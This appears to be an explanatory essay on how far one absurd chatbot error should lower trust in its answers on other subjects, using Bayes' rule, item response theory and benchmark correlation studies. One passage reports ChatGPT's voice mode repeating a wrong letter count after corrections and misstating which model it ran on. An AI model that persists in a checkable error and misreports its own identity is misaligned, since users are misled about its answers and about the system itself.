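# Should one glaring AI blunder lower trust in its answers on unrelated subjects?

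## What the question asks

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and they will then answer questions on nearly any subject. A model's reliability, meaning the share of its answers in a subject that are correct, varies by subject. Users rarely have a figure for it, so they rely on their own experience with the model. Sometimes they see it make a blunder, an error that looks absurd because the task seems so easy, and they have to decide whether to trust it less on other subjects. For example, someone who has just watched a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may have to decide whether to trust its answer about a lease.

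The best models of late 2026 still make such errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 24 November 2026) collects elementary tasks that leading models get wrong. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them (there are four). In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies failed both.

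Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematics papers by a then unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. Its running time is so slightly better than that of the familiar algorithm that Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects nobody to deploy it any time soon.

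The mugs and the theorems come from different models, so the contrast is a little unfair. Two versions of OpenAI's Astra model allow a closer comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four systems settled none. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest on the DeepMind exam, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, but it still made at least one mistake in nearly 8% of the exam's small groups of easy questions. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, explains that the phrase suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and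 can't do.

### Witnesses and newspapers

People faced the same problem with human sources long before there were chatbots, and they have reacted in opposite ways.

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") supports distrust. Under this common-law principle, a witness who testifies falsely about one matter is not credible about any. It dates back at least to the English treason trials of the late seventeenth century, including those over the Popish Plot, an invented Catholic conspiracy to kill Charles II, where defendants' lives depended on the testimony of sworn informers. The rule is probably older, since English courts of that century already accepted it widely. It was then a mandatory presumption, so judges had to treat any witness who had lied in testimony as unreliable.

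Many common-law jurisdictions now reject the maxim as a categorical rule. It survives in some American courts, mostly as permission for a jury to disregard the rest of a witness's testimony if it finds that the witness wilfully lied about something important. The jury may still believe parts of that testimony. Rejecting the categorical rule seems right, because a man who lies about where he spent the night to hide an affair can still be truthful about the car he saw outside.

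The novelist Crichton (2002) called the opposite reaction the Murray Gell-Mann amnesia effect, in a talk he gave in La Jolla, California, in April of that year (Geer, 2015). A reader opens the newspaper at an article on a subject he knows well, which was physics for Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate, and show business for Crichton. The reader finds the article full of mistakes, then turns the page and reads the foreign news as if the paper were more accurate there. Crichton admitted that he used Gell-Mann's name to make the effect sound more important. He also cited the courtroom maxim, which he said newspaper readers fail to apply.

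Crichton had no measurements of the effect. He mentioned Stanford research in which children said that popcorn shown on a television would fall out of its bag if someone turned the set upside down, but that concerns how literally people take what is on a screen. His reader may also not be making a mistake. A paper's physics story and its foreign news usually come from different reporters, so an error about physics is little reason to doubt the foreign correspondent. But the same editors approve both, and if the physics story went wrong because nobody at the paper checks facts, the foreign pages have the same weakness. One bad article can't show whether the fault lies with the reporter or with the paper's checking.

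A user who applied the maxim to a language model would stop asking it about leases after seeing it miscount the mugs, while a user with Crichton's amnesia would carry on as before. To choose a response between these extremes, a user needs some idea of how well a model's reliability in one subject predicts its reliability in another. Most of the evidence on that comes from benchmarks.

### Benchmarks and correlation

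A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers give it to many models and compare the scores, usually percentages of correct answers. The DeepMind exam, for example, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. On a single attempt, the top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which credits a model with a family only if it is consistently right across repeated attempts and variants. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

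Any such number depends heavily on how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if it passed a review for what they call "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd next to the model's other abilities. Because the exam consists of questions chosen this way, its error rate is almost certainly higher than the rate on easy questions in general. For the Erdős benchmark, by contrast, the mathematician Bloom picked 68 problems out of 652 for interest and difficulty. A model's 97% on one test and 3% on the other therefore can't be compared directly.

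To find out whether ability in one subject goes with ability in another, researchers give many models a benchmark in each and compute a correlation coefficient. If model $i$ scores $x_i$ on the first and $y_i$ on the second, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all the models, the usual coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

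The correlation coefficient always lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that models above average on one test are also above average on the other, roughly in proportion. A value near 0 means that there is little or no linear relationship between the two scores, and a negative value means that models strong on one test tend to be weak on the other. Some studies use the models' ranks instead of their scores, so that a single extreme model matters less.

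Suppose five invented models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on arithmetic and 55, 50, 70, 65 and 85 on law. The two weakest models in arithmetic are also the two weakest in law, the same model is strongest in both, and the correlation $r$ is 0.87. If every law score were 40 points lower, $r$ would still be 0.87, but the best model would get fewer than half of the law questions right. A high correlation means that models that do better than others in one subject tend to do better than others in the other, so a model that is good at arithmetic can still be unreliable in law.

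### Trust and reliance

Trust here means believing that a system will be right, and reliance means acting on its answer. People often do one without the other. A traveller at a border with a phone and no other source may act on a visa answer that he half disbelieves. A solicitor may think a model's case citations are nearly always genuine and still look up every one, because a single false citation in court would do so much damage.

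An experiment in which people rate their confidence in a machine measures trust, while one that counts how often they take its advice measures reliance. The two can change by very different amounts. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if she thinks it is at least 95% likely to be right. If a blunder lowers her estimate for each answer from 95% to 94%, she stops acting on any of them, even though her trust has hardly changed.

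### Two questions that look alike

Whether a model's mistake on subject A should make a user think it is probably worse at subject B than they had thought depends on what that user already knew. A correlation coefficient can support the claim that models that are good at A tend to be good at B, but that claim is about many models and isn't enough to justify the user's conclusion about this one.

Pupils who are good at mathematics tend to be good at French, so a teacher who sees a new pupil make a terrible mistake in a sum might reasonably lower her guess about the pupil's French a little. A teacher who has taught the pupil French for three years would learn almost nothing about it from the sum, because she already knows how good the pupil's French is. Likewise, someone who knows only that "an AI" wrote an answer can learn more from a blunder than someone who knows which model wrote it and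 how well that model does on legal questions.

A blunder also carries less information when most models make it. Early in 2026 a riddle spread online: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the 53 answered "walk" on a single try, including some of the leading models of the time. One reply, reprinted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, weighed the walk against the time needed to start the car, pull out and find a spot. The riddle is a poor way to tell good models from bad ones, since a user who saw a chatbot fail it learned mainly that it was like most of the others.

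Some failures may be specific to one trick question and hardly extend even to other questions on the same subject. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 questions meant to be trivially easy for people, all eight models failed three questions in every run and always got ten others right. Both kinds of question appeared within a single category. This evidence is limited, because each category had only five questions and the set wasn't formally tested on people. Still, it counts against concluding from one failure on an easy question that a model is bad at easy questions in general.

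The inference can also be stronger than the correlations would suggest if the error reveals something about the system that the user didn't know. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three instead of four, then spelled the word out letter by letter and still gave three, even after repeated corrections. It had also said it was running on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest generation. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand questions over to a stronger one but had not done so in this case.

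That gives a user who had believed the voice was GPT-6 good reason to trust its spoken answers less on every subject, including those unrelated to spelling, since the same older model may be behind both those answers and the miscount. The user learns almost nothing about what GPT-6 would type in reply to the same questions.

Old blunders also become weaker evidence over time, because the model that made them may no longer be the one answering. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, that language models did not yet seem better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would be producing far more results. He also expected his description to date quickly, and hundreds of papers from OpenAI appeared within two months. Someone whose low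 opinion of chatbots rests on a failure from a year ago is judging a system that is probably no longer in use.

### Mistakes and lies

The courtroom maxim developed around perjury, which limits how well it applies elsewhere. A witness who lies shows a willingness to deceive, and usually a motive. Both can affect his answers to any other question where the same motive applies. But if a witness honestly misremembers the colour of a car, perhaps because his memory for cars is imperfect or the light was bad, it would be odd to doubt his account of his own job.

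The voice system need not have been lying, although Landymore writes that it tried to "gaslight" its user. A system that miscounts letters can give the same wrong count every time somebody asks, and a system with no correct record of its own version can give the wrong name for it. The persistence is still more worrying than the miscount, which is a narrow fault. A system that spells out a word with four e's and keeps answering three has failed to check its answer against the letters it listed, and that kind of failure could also do damage in a conversation about a lease.

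If a model did give false answers in order to mislead, the old maxim would regain much of its force, because the same motive could affect answers on subjects that require different skills. A user usually can't tell from one false answer whether the model meant to mislead or was unable to answer correctly. A pattern of errors provides more evidence, because lies tend to occur where somebody benefits from them, and nobody benefits from an error like missing an e in "seventeen".

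## How far one error should lower trust elsewhere

### Good systems and poor ones

Suppose AI systems come in only two kinds. In every subject, a good system gives the right answer 95% of the time and a poor one 75%. A user doesn't know which kind she has. She sees it get one arithmetic question wrong and wants to know how likely it is to answer questions about leases correctly.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief when evidence comes in, answers this. It is easiest to use with odds: a 1 in 5 chance that the system is poor means odds of 1 to 4. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe the ideal reasoner as someone who multiplies her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more often a poor system makes the error than a good one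 does:

$$\frac{P(\text{poor}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{P(\text{poor})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{poor})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{good})}$$

Poor systems get 25% of questions wrong and good ones 5%, so the ratio is 5.

If the system is unfamiliar, the user may think it is equally likely to be poor or good. She then expects 85% of its answers to be right, halfway between 75% for a poor system and 95% for a good one. The error raises the odds that it is poor from even to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. She should now expect about 78% of its answers on leases to be right.

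If she knows the system well, she may start with only a 2% chance that it is poor, and so expect 94.6% accuracy on leases. The error turns odds of 2 to 98 into 10 to 98, or a chance of about 9%, and her expectation falls to 93.1%. The same mistake lowers her expectation by almost seven points for the unfamiliar system and a point and a half for the familiar one.

Correct answers are evidence too, but each one counts for less than an error. A poor system answers correctly 0.79 times as often as a good one (75/95), so it takes seven correct answers in a row to cancel a single error. A user who gives one failure more weight than one success isn't necessarily being unfair.

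### Which blunders separate good systems from poor ones

Under Bayes' rule, how much a blunder should lower trust depends on how much more often poor systems make it than good ones, not on how absurd it looks. If both make it equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's trust should not change. If poor systems make it ten times as often, trust in even the familiar system falls to 91.6%.

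| Likelihood ratio of the blunder | Expected accuracy elsewhere, unfamiliar system (85.0% before) | Expected accuracy elsewhere, familiar system (94.6% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 94.6% |
| 1.8 | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 91.6% |

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models everyday questions with a hidden snag. In one group of questions, as in the car-wash riddle, some object has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 60% of that group right, and Llama 4 Scout got 29%. If the first two stand for good systems and Llama for a poor one, the poor system fails about 1.8 times as often. A user who catches a familiar system in this kind of mistake should lower her expectation of its answers on unrelated subjects by about 0.3 points, a negligible amount.

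With the original riddle, the ratio can even drop below 1. When Opper asked each model the riddle ten times, the small, cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right and the much stronger GPT-5.2 was always wrong. A wrong answer would therefore suggest that it came from the stronger of those two models.

Li and colleagues show that a model can answer such a question correctly without noticing the catch. A model that leans towards driving will get the riddle right, but it will also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card. In their tests, GPT-OSS-120B got the riddle right largely because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. It is unclear whether something similar explains Gemini's perfect score.

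Performance on trick questions is related to ability. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 tasks around an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and padded them with distracting numbers. The share of traps that a model avoided ranged from 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a clear separation over so many tasks, and the more capable models generally did better.

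A single failure still does little to distinguish a poor system from a good one. MiniMax failed 91% of the tasks and Claude 45%, so MiniMax failed only about twice as often. The gap is small partly because Wu and colleagues kept tasks that a strong model had already failed, to expose weaknesses rather than estimate everyday error rates. Even a system that failed every task would fail only 2.2 times as often as Claude. A blunder can justify a large loss of trust only if good systems almost never make it.

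### Carrying the change to another subject

In the two-kind example, a system poor at arithmetic was always poor on leases too, so whatever the user learned about one applied fully to the other. Real systems are less uniform. Suppose a system that is poor at arithmetic has an 80% chance of being poor on leases, and one that is good at arithmetic has a 20% chance, which makes the correlation between the two 0.6. An arithmetic error still lowers the unfamiliar system's expected accuracy in arithmetic from 85% to 78.3%, a fall of 6.7 points. Its expected accuracy on leases falls 0.6 times as much, by 4 points to 81%.

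The general version, for reliabilities that can take any value, is

$$\Delta B = r \times \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A} \times \Delta A$$

Here $\Delta A$ is the change in the user's estimate of the system's reliability in subject A, where the error happened, and $\Delta B$ is the change she should expect in subject B. The correlation $r$ is between true reliability in A and in B across all the systems she could be using, as far as she knows. The standard deviations of those reliabilities are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. They are large if the systems range from terrible to excellent, and small if the systems are all about equally good. Knowing which model she is using makes both smaller.

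The formula comes from the regression line, the straight line that best predicts B from A, which has slope $r\sigma_B/\sigma_A$. It is exact when the relationship is linear and the error is evidence about B only through what it shows about A. But an error can also reveal something that directly affects every subject. For example, a miscount of letters might lead a user to discover that an older model is answering. The formula then gives too small a change.

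The easiest way to misuse the formula is to put in too large a $\Delta A$. A single answer is either right or wrong, but reliability is a rate over many answers, and one answer can't move a well-founded estimate of a rate very far. In the standard model that Biswas and colleagues use, the user's prior opinion has the weight of some number of imaginary earlier answers, $n_0$. After the $t$-th real answer, her estimate moves by

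$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m_{t-1}$ is her estimate just before it. Suppose she thinks the system is 90% reliable in arithmetic, and her opinion has the weight of 20 answers. One error changes the estimate by −0.9/21, so it falls 4.3 points to 85.7%. With the weight of 200 answers behind it, the estimate would fall by less than half a point.

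An estimate of 90% with the weight of 20 answers has a spread of about 6.5 points. If the spread for leases is 5 points and the correlation is 0.6, the arithmetic error should lower her estimate for leases by 0.6 × (5/6.5) × 4.3, or about 2 points. Someone who treated the wrong answer as a fall from 90% to zero would lower the leases estimate by 41 points.

For one error on an ordinary question, Bayes' rule also gives a shortcut that works for any prior opinion: the estimate for A falls by $\sigma_A^2/(1-m_A)$, where $m_A$ is her estimate of A before the error. Substituting this into the regression formula gives

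$$\text{fall in } B = \frac{r\,\sigma_A\,\sigma_B}{1-m_A}$$

The denominator is the error rate she expected, so an error has more effect when she expected few errors. But the spreads are in the numerator, so if she was already fairly sure how good the system is in either subject, the fall is small however much the error surprised her.

### When an easy mistake is worse than a hard one

So far, every arithmetic question has counted equally. But most people would be more alarmed by a system that failed at 7 + 5 than by one that failed at a difficult integral. Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed around standardised exams, shows when that greater alarm is justified.

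Researchers now apply the theory to language models. One reason, which *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, is that plain accuracy treats all questions equally, although some are easy or hard for nearly every model and others separate the models sharply. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

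where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance.

In this example, a strong system has ability 2, a weak one has ability 0, and the discrimination is 1. The last column of the table also includes a 2% chance that either system misses a question it would otherwise have got right.

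| Question | Strong system fails | Weak system fails | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Ratio with 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (b = −6) | 0.03% | 0.25% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Easy (b = −2) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Medium (b = 1) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Hard (b = 4) | 88.1% | 98.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without slips, the ratio falls steadily as the questions get harder. The strong system hardly ever fails an easy question, but both systems usually fail the hard one, so a failure there does little to tell them apart. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) builds this pattern, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, into its model of how people judge performance. Under this property, failing an easier task is stronger evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a harder one is stronger evidence of high ability.

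Discrimination matters as much as difficulty. In the example, doubling discrimination would raise the highest possible ratio from 7.4 to about 55. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. Two equally easy questions can differ greatly as evidence, and a user can't see the difference by reading them.

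Allowing for slips lowers the ratio most on the easiest questions. If both systems slip 2% of the time, almost all failures on the very easy question are slips, so the ratio there drops from 7.4 to 1.1. The failure that should lower trust most is then one on a fairly easy but not trivial question.

Exam researchers allow for slips with an extra parameter that caps the chance of success just below 100%. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* says the cap lets able people miss easy questions "without severely penalizing them". *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) illustrates the effect with an invented ten-question test. One candidate gets the first five questions right and the last five wrong, and the plain two-parameter model estimates his ability at 0.06. Another has the same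 record except that he also misses the easiest question, which lowers his estimate to −0.76. If the model allows for lucky guesses but not for slips, his estimate drops to −1.64, because his successes on the harder questions may have been luck. If the model instead allows a 2% slip rate, and guessing only on questions far too hard for him, his estimate returns to 0.06, so the mistake barely lowers it.

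The plain model gives −0.76 to anyone who misses exactly one of those first five questions, whichever one it is. This is consistent with the monotone likelihood ratio, because a candidate who misses the easiest question and passes the fifth has done something harder than one who does the reverse. When the questions discriminate equally, the extra penalty for missing an easier question exactly cancels the extra credit for passing a harder one. Likewise, if a user watches a system prove a theorem and then miscount some mugs, and she counts the mugs against it because they were easy, she also has to count the theorem in its favour because it was hard.

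It is uncertain how often language models slip in this sense. For human exams, Jian and colleagues cite a 1981 analysis of thousands of students in which lowering the cap to 99% or 98% made no practical difference. The timing of mistakes can matter more. Rulison and Loken (2009) showed in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* that when a computerised test chooses each question according to the answers so far, early mistakes can leave able students with much too low an estimate even after 45 questions. A user who reacts to an early blunder by giving a system only trivial tasks runs a similar risk, because she will rarely see it do anything that could change her mind.

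### Easy for whom?

The difficulty $b$ in the formula measures how hard a question is for the systems being compared. If strong models fail a question nearly as often as weak ones, it belongs with the hard questions in the table, even if a child could answer it.

People often assume that what is hard for them is hard for an AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. They tested this assumption on one system, the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, using 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, against 67% for adults recruited online. But it failed around a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, from those that almost all the adults got right to those that most got wrong. With a system like that, there is no reason to treat a failure on a question that people find easy as especially revealing.

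*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated how difficult the questions in six test sets are for models, using the results of more than 4,000 models on each. It compared these estimates with measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the human measures had little or no positive correlation with difficulty for the models. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. But school grade and number of steps are rough measures of how often people fail, so the true agreement between difficulty for people and for models may be somewhat better.

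*HUME* (2025) found more agreement. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and language-model scores was 0.52. This needn't conflict with the other results, since *HUME* compared whole tasks and the other two studies compared single questions within a test. People and models may roughly agree on which kinds of work are hard but still disagree on which questions are. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) also found a mismatch between questions when language models mark pupils' short answers. The questions on which human markers disagree are not reliably the ones that the models mark badly.

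People can also misjudge how easy a question is for others. When Opper had 10,000 people answer the car-wash riddle, 28.5% chose to walk.

Other models' results on the same question are a better guide to how hard it is for AI. If a system gets a question wrong that most similar systems get right, that is a reason to doubt the system.

### Screenshots

Most people hear about more blunders than they witness, and the ones they hear about were selected by the people who shared them. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is absurd, it produces a thousand absurd answers daily, any of which somebody might post. The error rate is invented, but the scale is realistic. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025.

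Now suppose a rival chatbot with as many users gives ten thousand absurd answers a day, ten times as many as the first. If only the funniest two or three from each spread, a reader sees about the same number of screenshots from both. The likelihood ratio of "I saw a ridiculous answer from this chatbot online" is therefore close to 1, despite the tenfold difference in error rates.

A blunder in the user's own work is stronger evidence. Someone who asks 20 ordinary questions a day would wait about 137 years, on average, for an error that occurs once in a million answers. If she gets one in her first week, she has good reason to think that the rate is higher, and the likelihood ratio between the two chatbots is the full 10. This doesn't apply if she typed in a riddle she had found online, because other people had already picked it out for making chatbots fail.

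A system with a low error rate can still make a huge number of errors. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test of 4,326 Google searches by the start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*. The AI summaries above the search results were right 91% of the time with the Gemini 3 model. At Google's scale, the other 9% amounts to millions of wrong answers an hour. Google said the study had "serious holes", but even a far lower error rate would produce more wrong answers than anyone could post.

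### Testing the subject itself

A user who needs answers about leases can also stop reasoning from arithmetic and test the system on leases. Suppose she asks $n$ questions whose answers she can check, and the system gets them all right. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the error rate with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

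If a system answers twenty out of twenty questions correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 14%, because a system with an error rate of 14% or more would get all twenty right at most 5% of the time. Sixty out of sixty lowers the bound to about 5%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row. When every answer is correct, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same figures. A single error among twenty raises the bound from 14% to about 22%.

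A short test in the relevant subject outweighs a blunder in an unrelated one. In the two-kind example, the arithmetic error left the unfamiliar system at 78.3%. Twenty correct answers about leases would raise that to 94.2%. Without the arithmetic error, the same answers would have raised it to 94.8%, so after the test the blunder makes a difference of less than one point.

All of this assumes that the test questions resemble the ones she will ask. Testing the AI on twenty questions about notice periods puts no upper limit on its error rate for questions about a disputed repair clause. The questions also have to differ from one another, since asking one question twenty times tests only that question. Even for a single question, one correct answer isn't good evidence that the AI will get it right again. Perplexity's Sonar got the car-wash riddle right in Opper's first trial and wrong in all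 ten repeats.

A model can do much worse on questions that differ only slightly from the ones it was tested on. Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday choices with a hidden snag, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly essentially every time. A perfect score on 100 questions would normally put the error rate below 3%. But when they changed a word or two in each question to remove the snag, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry, the model chose wrongly 18% of the time, acting as if the snag were still there. The people who checked the questions chose wrongly 10% of the time.

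The user must also be able to check the answers. Someone who knows no property law can't do that alone, but she could use questions that a solicitor has already answered.

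## How closely benchmark scores in different subjects move together

A user who can't test a system on leases has to judge it partly by its answers on other subjects. How much an arithmetic error should affect her judgment depends on the correlation between the two subjects, which the lease example assumed to be 0.6. Researchers have measured many correlations between benchmarks and report averages mostly between 0.56 and 0.82. Some of these figures are higher than they would otherwise be because they compare old models with new ones.

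### From a table of scores to a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They compute the correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a square grid called a correlation matrix. With 15 benchmarks, there are 105 pairs.

Take the five invented models that scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on arithmetic and 55, 50, 70, 65 and 85 on law. Suppose they also score 40, 60, 50, 80 and 70 on coding. Their correlation matrix is

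| | Arithmetic | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Law | 0.87 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general intelligence caused it.

Principal component analysis measures how much of such a table one number per model could replace. It first puts the tests on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives model $i$ a standardised score $z_{ij}$ on test $j$. It then looks for the weights $w_j$ that make the combined score

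$$G_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

vary as much as possible from model to model, on the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. These weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of $G$ is the matching eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. Each of the $K$ standardised tests has a variance of 1, so this first component holds a share $\lambda_1/K$ of the total.

For the invented models, the weights are 0.64, 0.55 and 0.53, and $\lambda_1$ is 2.40. One number per model therefore accounts for 80% of the variance in three tests. A second component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on until none is left.

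These shares are easy to overrate. If every pair of tests had the same correlation $r$, the first component's share would be

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With four tests, the first component would account for 25% of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated, and 62.5% if each pair had a correlation of 0.5.

Factor analysis is a close relative that allows each test some variation of its own. In its simplest form it treats a standardised score as

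$$z_{ij} = \ell_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general level, the loading $\ell_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on that level, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to the model's result on that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. When a single dimension like $g$ accounts for much of the shared variation, researchers call it a general factor.

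Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers often use a form of parallel analysis to check that theirs reflects more than chance. They shuffle each column separately, which removes any real link between the tests, rerun the analysis, and repeat both steps thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

### What the tables show

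Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a mixed category, and computed the rank correlations between them. The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's data page swaps the last two figures in one sentence and elsewhere counts 17 benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports 15 benchmarks and a higher median for pairs in the same category.

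The gap between 0.68 and 0.79 is surprisingly small. A mathematics benchmark predicts which models will do well at coding nearly as accurately as another coding benchmark does.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even simpler pattern across many more models. In a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings, or correlations with that factor, ran from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines. Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out jobs at a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83. Multiplying the last two loadings gives a predicted correlation of 0.64 between scores on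 Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench.

Older studies also found positive correlations, but differed on how many factors explained them. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors fitted the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The factors correlated moderately with one another, from 0.22 to 0.51. With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted rather poorly, although a second statistical method grouped the tasks similarly.

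In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, they found a dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought "achievement" was a better name for it than "intelligence" because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

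Studies disagree about whether one factor or several explain benchmark scores, largely because each team had different models and tests. The *ADELE technical blog* makes this point and adds that existing sets of benchmarks cover only part of what models can do. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), for instance, splits what earlier work called "language understanding" into several skills, including comprehension of long documents.

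*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) modeled scores like Epoch's using four skills: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-skill model predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But the analysis also included human test-takers, who find the puzzles easy and the science hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both, so some of the improvement probably comes from including humans. The four skills also depend on added assumptions, because only 6% of the score table was filled. Without them, repeated runs settled on different answers.

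For someone who has just seen a blunder, whether these benchmarks cover subjects like hers matters more than the number of factors. Mathematics, coding and science questions are fairly similar to one another. Burnell and colleagues included two tasks related to law, and neither fitted the factors well. In one version of their analysis, a task about choosing the case that supports a legal argument had the weakest loading, 0.32, and questions from the American law school admission test loaded on no factor at all. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and may have been mostly guessing on these tasks, which would hide any connection. Even so, it is uncertain how well Epoch's 0.68 reflects the link between a model's skill at counting letters and its skill at reading a lease.

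### General ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were positive for every benchmark and similar for the main benchmarks, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is close to a plain average.

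A weaker second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tasks where a model uses software over many steps, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

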